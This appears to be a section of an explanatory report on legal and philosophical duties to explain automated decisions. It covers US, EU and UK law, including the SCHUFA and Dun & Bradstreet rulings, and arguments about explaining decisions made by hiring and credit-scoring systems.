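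California offers the fuller account, but only to people who ask for it. They can learn the system's purpose, the output it produced about them, how it processed their information to produce that output, and how the business used the result. To ask, they have to remember a notice they saw before the decision.

Colorado's Act does not cover many of the classifiers that businesses use. It excludes fraud prevention, content moderation and customer service triage, so a bank would have no duties to customers under the Act when it sorts their complaints by urgency.

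### From a description to reasons in Colorado

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026 and that the governor signed a narrower replacement in May. The new Act requires a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, but does not mention principal reasons.

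The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require a firm to give the principal reasons for a decision specifically and accurately. As in Regulation B, a reference to internal standards or policies would not be enough. Other parts of the draft are stricter than Regulation B. If an employer rejected somebody because it inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and address, it would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. A landlord that doubled a deposit because of a risk score would have to give the tenant the score, say 82 out of 100, and name the information that went into it. Being unable to explain the principal reasons accurately would itself be a breach. A firm could withhold trade secrets as long as it told the person that it was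 doing so.

The draft includes sample letters. In one, an employee misses a promotion because of six years of performance scores and a technical test. In another, a tenant has to pay a $2,500 deposit because they lack a rental history. In a third, an automated system rejects a home insurance claim because of the customer's past claims and an inference, from where they live, that they are likely to make more. Neither reason has any obvious bearing on whether this claim is valid. The letter would still be a good one under the draft, which cautions that its examples do not imply that the information used is appropriate or lawful. Like Regulation B, the draft is concerned with whether the stated reasons are true and leaves their relevance to other laws.

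The draft would change little for lenders in practice. A lender that already sends a proper federal notice within 30 days would not need to send a second letter, but would have to add information about the system and the applicant's rights in Colorado.

The wording may still change, since the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt final rules. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the revised draft go beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The first objection could apply to a requirement to give principal reasons, since the Act requires only a description. The state can reasonably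 answer that the legislature told the attorney general to work out the details so that people get "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions.

Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty to explain, so a rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing explanation. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a curable violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The department has announced that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt, though Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding.

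### Could Congress override the states?

Congress could block both states' laws, but proposals to do so were still drafts this autumn. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would suspend some state AI laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft is aimed at state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Most of the duties in California and Colorado might survive the suspension because they fall on companies that use a model to decide about people. Colorado's requirement that developers supply documentation to those companies looks more vulnerable. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and its effect on rules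 about hiring or housing would depend on the final text.

On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on schedule. If Congress overrode them, lenders would still have to give reasons under ECOA, because ECOA is federal law. A case like Earnest might also survive, since Massachusetts relied on a general consumer protection statute rather than a law about AI.

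## What explanation do EU and UK law require?

In the EU, the general right to an explanation comes from data protection law, so it applies to any kind of business, including lenders, employers, landlords and phone companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a firm has to tell people in advance that it automates important decisions and roughly how, but people have to ask for an explanation of their own case.

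### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A firm may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

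Article 15 gives people the right to access their own data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to a decision of this kind can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

These conditions exclude many commercial classifiers. The bank's complaint sorter runs without human involvement, but putting a complaint in a slower queue would hardly count as a significant effect. If a recruiter considers a candidate's score but genuinely makes their own decision, that decision is not solely automated, however much it matters to the candidate. Credit agencies once seemed to be excluded for a similar reason, because they calculate scores but leave the lending decision to somebody else.

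### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether these articles contain a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that they do not in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding. The binding safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation. On their reading, Article 15(1)(h) entitles people only to a general description of the system, which a firm could write before making any decisions.

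Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their other rights. A general description does little to help someone contest a refusal. Under the sceptics' reading, the lender could tell the loan applicant who scored 0.40 that it considers income, debts and missed payments. Under the other reading, it would have to say something about why this applicant failed. The two sides disagreed, roughly, about whether the law requires a global explanation or a local one.

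### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused credit to a consumer because of their SCHUFA score. The consumer asked SCHUFA to provide information about the logic behind the score and to erase data.

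SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the consumer could not have got a useful explanation from either of them. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

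Under this test, whether an agency has made a decision depends on how its customers use the score. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two lenders. One refuses everybody above a cut-off, while the other treats the score as one of ten considerations and often overrides it. The agency has made a decision about the first lender's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, and it may not know how each lender uses the score. The Court did not say how much reliance is enough. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which, as the law firm Michalsons explains, had to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

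### Dun & Bradstreet: what the firm must explain

The law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that SCHUFA settled whose decision it was but not how much the person affected may learn about it. The CJEU answered that second question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in an Austrian court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not let her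 understand how the score was produced.

The agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. She sued again. The Vienna court then noticed that the information the agency had given her, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although she had been refused on the assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The information and the assessment could not both be accurate accounts of the decision.

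The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose a great deal:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

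The CJEU chose a different standard, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result. Its main argument, which is close to that of Selbst and Powles, is that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It used recital 71 to support this reading, so the absence of the word "explanation" from Article 22 did not help the agency.

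The firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the firm used. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, as it is under Regulation B in the US. A complex procedure does not excuse the firm from this duty. If the agency had used one profile for the phone operator and shown CK a different result, it would have to give her the profile it had used and explain why the two differed.

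Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The ruling does not forbid a firm to supply the formula as well, but the firm must also give an explanation the person can understand.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which in the loan example could leave out the disputed missed payment. The right of access also lets the applicant ask for a copy of the data, where they would find the missed payment, but they would have to work out for themselves that it mattered.

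The suggestion leaves national courts some room, because the CJEU wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient. A letter with one figure may be too little where a model uses 50 features, since the Court also expects the firm to tell the person which data it used.

### Can a firm plead trade secrecy?

It is reasonable for firms to keep their models secret, because a competitor might copy a model that cost a lot to build, and applicants might learn how to manipulate it.

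Even a short explanation reveals something about the model. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that either £25,000 more income or £10,000 less debt would have changed the outcome. If those figures were exact, a competitor who knew that the formula was linear could infer that a pound of debt counts two and a half times as much as a pound of income. With a second letter, sent to somebody with a different payment record, the competitor could work out the lender's whole dividing line between approval and refusal. Each letter reveals much less about a nonlinear model with hundreds of features. Firms with simple models, which are the easiest to explain, therefore have the most to fear from explanations.

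The CJEU accepted that trade secrets can limit what a person may see, but the firm does not decide whether they do. A firm that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. Because the authority or court must decide case by case, the CJEU found an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret incompatible with the GDPR.

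The balancing can lead to partial disclosure, but it should not end in a refusal to provide any information. This is stricter than the draft rules in Colorado, under which a firm could withhold a trade secret as long as it told the person it was doing so. It is also slower; CK won her first court ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

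In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut the cost of compliance. The amendments would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which firms may make them. A firm could also call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. These changes would make it easier for an online lender to refuse people automatically, but they would not settle what the lender has to tell them afterwards.

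None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. Until those negotiations end, the present Article 22 and the two rulings apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

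The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has its own right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that a firm bases on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the firm to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

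The main difference between Article 86 of the AI Act and the GDPR is that Article 86 can apply even when a human made the decision. Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30 applications before choosing one. Under Article 86, a candidate ranked 40th could learn that the ranking kept their application from being read. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, they would first have to argue that the ranking was in effect the decision. SCHUFA gives that argument some support, but the case concerned a credit agency.

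The duty falls on the firm that uses the system, so a lender that buys in scores has to get enough information from its supplier to give the explanation. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused credit by a fully automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR.

Enforcement looks weaker too. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 86 is not on the list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state must set its own penalties for other breaches. Under the GDPR, a firm that ignores a person's rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Someone who gets no explanation under Article 86 can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products.

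### Has Article 86 started to apply?

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls these stand-alone systems, as opposed to AI built into regulated products such as machines.

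Article 86 still applies from August 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the duties of those who make and use them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, under "Remedies", and has no date of its own, so it follows the Act's general date. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the amendments left that date unchanged.

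The right has formally existed for four months, but it probably has nothing to apply to yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that the list is already in force.

The second obstacle is harder to overcome. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system predates the new start date in December 2027, the Act applies to the firms that make or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system in use today from the Act for now, apart from its outright prohibitions.

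It may exempt some of them for much longer. A lender could keep using a scoring system from 2025 without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since a firm can explain a decision without rebuilding its product, but a rejected candidate who needs an explanation today would be unwise to count on that.

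The delay matters most for people like the candidate ranked 40th, whose case may fall outside the GDPR because a recruiter made the final choice. It affects borrowers less because they have a separate, newer right.

### Consumer credit

Member states have had to apply the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit since 20 November 2026. Its Article 18 covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is only part of the decision. A lender therefore cannot avoid the article's requirements by having a loan officer sign off on the score.

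The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, where it used automated processing, mention the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result. The lender does not have to include the reasons in that first message, so here too the consumer has to ask for them.

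The directive also restricts what may go into the assessment. The information must be relevant, accurate and about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders may not use social networks as a source, or sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Regulation B in the US would let a lender refuse someone for typing their name in capitals, as long as the lender stated that reason in the letter. A European lender would struggle to justify using capitals as information about someone's finances. This rule requires the data to be relevant to the task, but it doesn't cover how a model uses them. A model could still use a permitted item, such as a particular type of expense, as a shortcut.

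A consumer's access to these rights depends on where they live, because a directive binds member states, which must then pass laws that bind lenders. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) gave them until 20 November 2025 to do so. On 1 October 2026 the Commission was still calling on Cyprus and 15 other states to transpose the directive fully, according to Κωστάκη's Cyprus News Agency report, *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας* (2026). Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Spain had two months to adapt its law. In a country without such a law, a consumer normally cannot enforce the directive against a private lender and has to rely on the GDPR instead.

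The directive would probably not help CK, because it does not generally treat an ongoing service that the customer pays for in instalments as credit.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been in force since February 2026. They largely drop the requirement that a firm show contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent before it automates a significant decision. Similar restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

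In return, the firm must always have safeguards that give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A lender is therefore unlikely to avoid these rules by employing a loan officer who always follows the score.

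The UK has also kept the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, but how much detail this requires is less certain than in the EU. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet were both decided after Brexit, so UK courts may take them into account but do not have to follow them. Because the UK and EU wording is identical, a British applicant would have a good case that a formula is not an explanation, but a lender could dispute it. The AI Act and the new credit directive are not part of UK law.

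### Four levels of legal demand

*Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) sorts legal demands by how much of a model a firm has to reveal. From weakest to strongest, the demands are for the main features behind a decision, a list of all the features, an account of how they combined, and the whole model.

For the refused loan applicant, the main features might be the debts and the missed payment. The full list of features would also include income. An account of how the features combined would give the amount each one added to or subtracted from the total. The whole model is the formula with its weights and cut-off.

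Bibal and colleagues also match the levels to techniques. Post hoc methods can identify the main features a complex model uses and give some insight into how features combined in one decision. A list of all the features is unwieldy when there are very many, so a developer may have to build the model with fewer. Only an interpretable model can meet a requirement to provide the whole model, since nobody could understand a neural network from its weights.

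They placed the official GDPR guidelines at two levels because the guidelines call for "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. They read "criteria" as all the features and "rationale" as how the features combine. Dun & Bradstreet, which came five years later, points to both levels, because the person must learn which data the firm used and the principles by which it used them. The placements below apply the same scale to the newer rules.

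| Rule | What the person can learn | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which personal data the firm used, and the procedure and principles it applied | All features that are personal data, and in outline how they combine |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | Probably how the features combine |
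| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Main features |
| UK data protection law | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved | At least the main features, with the upper limit unsettled |
| Regulation B (US) | The principal reasons | Main features |

None of these rules entitles an applicant to the whole model. The Vienna expert's list would have come close to disclosing it. Under the trade-secret procedure, a court or authority may see that much detail without passing it on to the applicant.

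The scale is a poor guide to which explanation a court will accept. The formula would have ranked at the top, but a court would not have accepted it as an explanation to CK. It might have been enough to tell her which changes in her data would have got her the phone contract.

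## Is there a moral duty to explain a decision?

US federal law generally lets an employer use its own software to reject a job applicant without giving a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs the applicant, and those who think it does disagree about why. Their arguments require different explanations, some meant for people other than the applicant.

Suppose a chain of shops receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs and can interview 50 people. The chain buys a screening tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100, and automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. One applicant, who has worked in shops for six years, scores 52. The tool marks people down for long gaps between jobs, and it misread a date on this CV and counted a 14-month gap that never happened. Neither the applicant nor the chain knows about the error.

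### Correcting mistakes and planning ahead

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, which has to earn its place by protecting something important at a bearable cost. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy (influencing rules, planning around them and challenging mistakes), at least in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
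2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Providing explanations does not cost so much that anyone could reasonably object.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The first premise covers some private firms, because Vredenburgh counts an institution as unavoidable if it provides goods that people can hardly do without. Most people need a job, although they don't have to get one from this particular chain.

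The case of Kyle Behm tests the third premise. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone, so it may seem that Behm didn't need an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have known what to do with the score. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit record may not know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use is doubtful.

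On this view, people need to know the rule, the reasons for it, and, in general terms, what helps a person satisfy it. The chain would have to tell the applicant that it marks down gaps of more than a year because it expects people with such gaps to leave sooner, but it would not have to trace how the tool arrived at 52.

Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their debt notices without any details of their own case. The job applicant would be worse off, because a rejection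 contains no figure to check. The applicant would know they had no gap and might suspect an error, but only a local explanation that mentioned the 14 months would confirm it.

Vredenburgh might not require even the general rule here, because one employer's rejection usually harms a person less than a refusal of credit. A duty to explain might then arise only when there is evidence of unfairness, such as a suspicious pattern in who gets hired. Vredenburgh also leaves open how far the right extends into the labour market. To help people use abstract explanations, Vredenburgh proposes free expert advisers, who could also spot patterns across many rejected applicants.

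Cordasco and Véliz (2026) accept that self-advocacy matters but deny that it can support a general right to explanation. An explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and somebody can check it. They argue that requiring such explanations makes an organisation's decisions less accurate when it has to discover what it is looking for as it goes along. For example, the best candidate for the chain's head of design might have a strength that nobody had thought to put in the advertisement. The objection is weaker for shop assistants, since the chain is already applying one fixed procedure to 1,000 people. Cordasco and Véliz think that an organisation can still owe a detailed explanation for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

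### Decisions on proper grounds

Vredenburgh's argument depends on what the applicant could do with an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl (*What we owe to decision-subjects*, 2023) look instead at how the firm reached its decision. They argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both what the decision-maker does and what it knows or has reason to believe.

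Applied to hiring, the argument might be that the chain owes each applicant a decision based on facts that bear on the job. To meet that duty, it would need good grounds for believing that its tool responds to such facts. If it didn't know what the tool responds to, it would lack those grounds and would wrong the applicant even if the rejection were correct.

The chain therefore needs an explanation before the applicant does. It would have to find out that employment gaps lower the score, ask whether they predict how well people work in a shop, and check that the tool reads dates correctly. For this it would need a global explanation and a test of the inputs, and it would owe that effort even to applicants who never ask for a reason.

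The chain could reply that a good track record is a proper ground, because if high scorers have made better staff for years, the scores must reflect something relevant. But a tool that relies on a shortcut can produce the same record until conditions change, and the record would not show that the tool had misread this CV. How much more the chain has to know depends on how much individual attention it owes to 1,000 strangers, who would not get much from a recruiter spending 20 seconds on each CV either.

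### Who answers for the rejection?

Suppose the applicant complains and the manager blames the software. The vendor replies that its customers choose their own cut-offs, and its engineers cannot explain why this CV scored 52. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where somebody ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody seems to be.

The argument from answerability starts with the premise that anyone who seriously damages another person's prospects should be able to give and defend their reasons. A firm that does not know why it rejected somebody cannot do this, so it should not make decisions it cannot explain. Compensation is no substitute for an explanation, because the chain could apologise and send the applicant £500 without learning what had gone wrong, and the tool would go on misreading dates.

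*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that people who ask "why?" want a justification as well as a cause, and that the humans using the system have to supply the justification. "The tool took off 15 points for a gap" states only the cause. A justification would be "People with gaps tend to leave early, and training replacements is expensive", which the applicant can dispute. Rubel, Castro and Pham warn that people can also use algorithms to distance themselves from morally suspect actions, which they call laundering one's agency. For example, a manager who would be ashamed to reject parents for the years they spent at home could buy a tool that does it.

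Buijsman (2026) acknowledges in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that philosophers dispute whether responsibility is ever really missing in such cases. In this case, the chain is responsible for buying the tool, setting the cut-off and deciding that nobody would read the rejected CVs, and it can answer for those choices however opaque the model is. But it cannot explain why it rejected this person. The argument therefore requires a record of who made which choices, as well as the reason for the individual score.

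### Power over other people

Seth Lazar's argument is political. It appears in a draft, Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, and has these steps:

1. Computational systems give some people new or greater power over others, meaning that they can shape others' prospects, options and attitudes without others being able to do the same to them.
2. Such power is generally permissible only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the right to use it.
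3. Neither condition holds unless members of the political community can find out whether it does.
4. They can find out only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions.
5. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

The third premise is the most contentious, since one might think that secret power could still be rightful. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter. The computer may have chosen this person, but neither of you can show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

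A firm owes this duty mainly to the community, and only secondarily to the person affected. It need not explain every decision at the time, but a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out how the system works. For the screening tool, this would mean disclosing the rules it is supposed to apply, the data behind it, and the people who made the main design choices. The public would also need to know whether a trivial change to a CV could reverse the result, and whether an equally good model would have rejected different people. Such an account could be very useful to a journalist or regulator. The applicant might learn from it that the tool penalises gaps in a CV, but not that it had found one in theirs.

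All of this applies less clearly to a chain of shops. Lazar includes companies that assess credit, price insurance and decide what people see online, but makes an exception for decisions that are properly one's own, such as some gifts and choices about personal relationships. A shopkeeper choosing an assistant comes fairly close to the exception, although discrimination law already limits that choice. The idea of authorisation also fits employers awkwardly, because they are not elected to use power on citizens' behalf, as governments are. One could reply that the law permits firms to hire on conditions that the public sets and can change. Still, in a notice about the published version, Lazar's research group, MINT, describes the requirement as one on "governing power", which suits a state or a large platform better than a single employer.

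The argument is stronger against the vendor. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of US jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. A vendor that screens applicants for 100 employers has a similar reach, which no single hiring manager had.

### Arbitrary refusals, one at a time and everywhere

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Lazar cites on this concentration of power, do not think that a single arbitrary rejection wrongs anyone. Suppose the tool marks down graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be poor workers. This is arbitrary in their sense because it does not serve even the chain's own aims. But an applicant who objected only to the arbitrariness would have to claim that the chain has a duty to them to pursue its own interests competently,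 and it is hard to see why it would. Creel and Hellman accept that an employer may wrong people by ignoring criteria it has announced, and that it does wrong them by rejecting them because of their race, but the wrong in those cases is the broken promise or the discrimination.

The argument from proper grounds has a problem if an employer may hire on a whim, because the employer may then presumably use a model that selects arbitrarily. Defenders of the argument have to show that applying for a job gives a person some claim to proper consideration. That is plausible if the employer advertised its criteria and made every applicant fill in a two-hour questionnaire, but less plausible if someone sent in a CV unasked.

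Creel and Hellman object when many employers make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of being rejected by all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so about three people are rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same tool, they reject the same 2,000 people. The total number of wrongful rejections is 10,000 either way, but with a shared tool they all fall on people who have no other employer to try.

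Real employers would fall somewhere in between, since they read the same CVs and share some prejudices. Competition among vendors might not help much, because different models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A tool that isn't arbitrary can also do this harm. Even if long gaps did predict that people would leave early, a shared penalty would shut the same people out everywhere, and the savings to employers might not justify that harm.

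Creel and Hellman propose varying the decisions. A vendor could keep several about equally accurate models and pick one at random for each application. If five models each wrongly rejected a different fifth of the qualified people, the number rejected by all five employers would fall from 2,000 back to about three. Equally accurate models probably wrongly reject some of the same people, so the real gain would be smaller.

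This works without an explanation, and an explanation would not achieve the same thing. If five employers truthfully told an applicant that they had rejected her because of a genuine employment gap, she would still be out of work. An explanation is very useful, however, when the shared tool has made a factual error, such as a wrong date, because the applicant can then correct it with all five employers. Vredenburgh notes that people have less need of personal explanations where lenders use a variety of scoring models. If that is right, widespread use of one screening tool strengthens the applicant's claim to an explanation, even if no single employer's rejection would have been serious enough to justify that claim.

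### Are human recruiters any less opaque?

People are often bad at explaining their own decisions. A recruiter may say that a candidate lacked experience when the real cause was the candidate's accent or the recruiter's hunger. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan therefore suspect a double standard, in which critics demand explanations from machines that human decision-makers sometimes cannot give. Some human decisions also hardly differ from automated ones. A post on the APA Blog (2023) points out that approving loans by credit score could be essentially the same procedure whether a person or a computer does it.

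The best reply is to apply the same standard to human and automated decisions. Vredenburgh's argument covers any institution with enough power over people, and its opening example, Kafka's *The Trial*, involves no computer. We should also compare the classifier with the hiring process rather than with the recruiter's brain. An employer can write down its criteria, require a reason for each rejection and have a second person review disputed ones. These measures let others judge whether the stated reason is good enough, even though they don't reveal what the first recruiter was thinking. An automatic rejection that nobody reviews lacks these protections unless someone builds them back into the chain.

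The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's inner workings, because no recruiter could give an equivalent account of their own thinking. But none of the four arguments requires that much. The objection also does not excuse the chain for failing to find out that its tool penalises gaps, since the chain could ask a recruiter whether they do the same and check the answer against past decisions.

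### Accuracy instead of explanation

Alex London's objection comes from medicine, where doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone understood why. According to Buijsman, London (2019) concludes that when we don't know the underlying causes, it is a mistake to put explainability ahead of accuracy, because patients suffer when a less accurate system misses their disease. A less accurate system can also harm job applicants. If a readable tool wrongly rejects 15 in every 100 good applicants and an opaque one wrongly rejects 10, choosing the readable tool means rejecting five more good applicants, and a clear letter explaining why would be little comfort to them.

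Buijsman replies that a more accurate model doesn't always lead people to make more accurate decisions. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with the help of AI. Those who had an 85% accurate system did worse than those who had a 75% accurate one, apparently because they paid less attention. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people check such advice, but concedes that existing methods have mostly failed to do so. The reply also doesn't apply to the chain's automatic rejections, because no recruiter takes part in them. And Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results once its effect on users is taken into account, concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

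In hiring, a better reply is that the employer rarely knows how accurate its tool is. A doctor can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, but the chain never learns how the other 980 people would have done, just as a lender never learns whether the borrowers it refused would have repaid. The chain could test the tool by interviewing and hiring some low scorers. Until somebody does, the vendor's accuracy figure may only measure how often the tool agrees with past recruiters.

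Durán and Jongsma, who also defend opaque systems, argue that a reliable system must make sense to experts as well as do well in tests. A system that infers criminality from faces would therefore fail, however good its test results. This requirement would rule out some bad products, but it is harder to apply to a tool that assesses CVs, because a CV contains both relevant and irrelevant facts. To judge whether the tool uses the relevant ones, experts would need some form of explanation or test that shows what it responds to.

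### Other means to the same ends

Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that people want explanations as a means to other goals, which they can often reach without them. Buijsman summarises three examples. If the chain wants to justify trusting a tool, evidence that the tool is reliable may be enough. If it wants to prevent discrimination, it can compare the results for different groups. If a recruiter disagrees with the tool, just knowing which features it considered may help. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, adds that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from some systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

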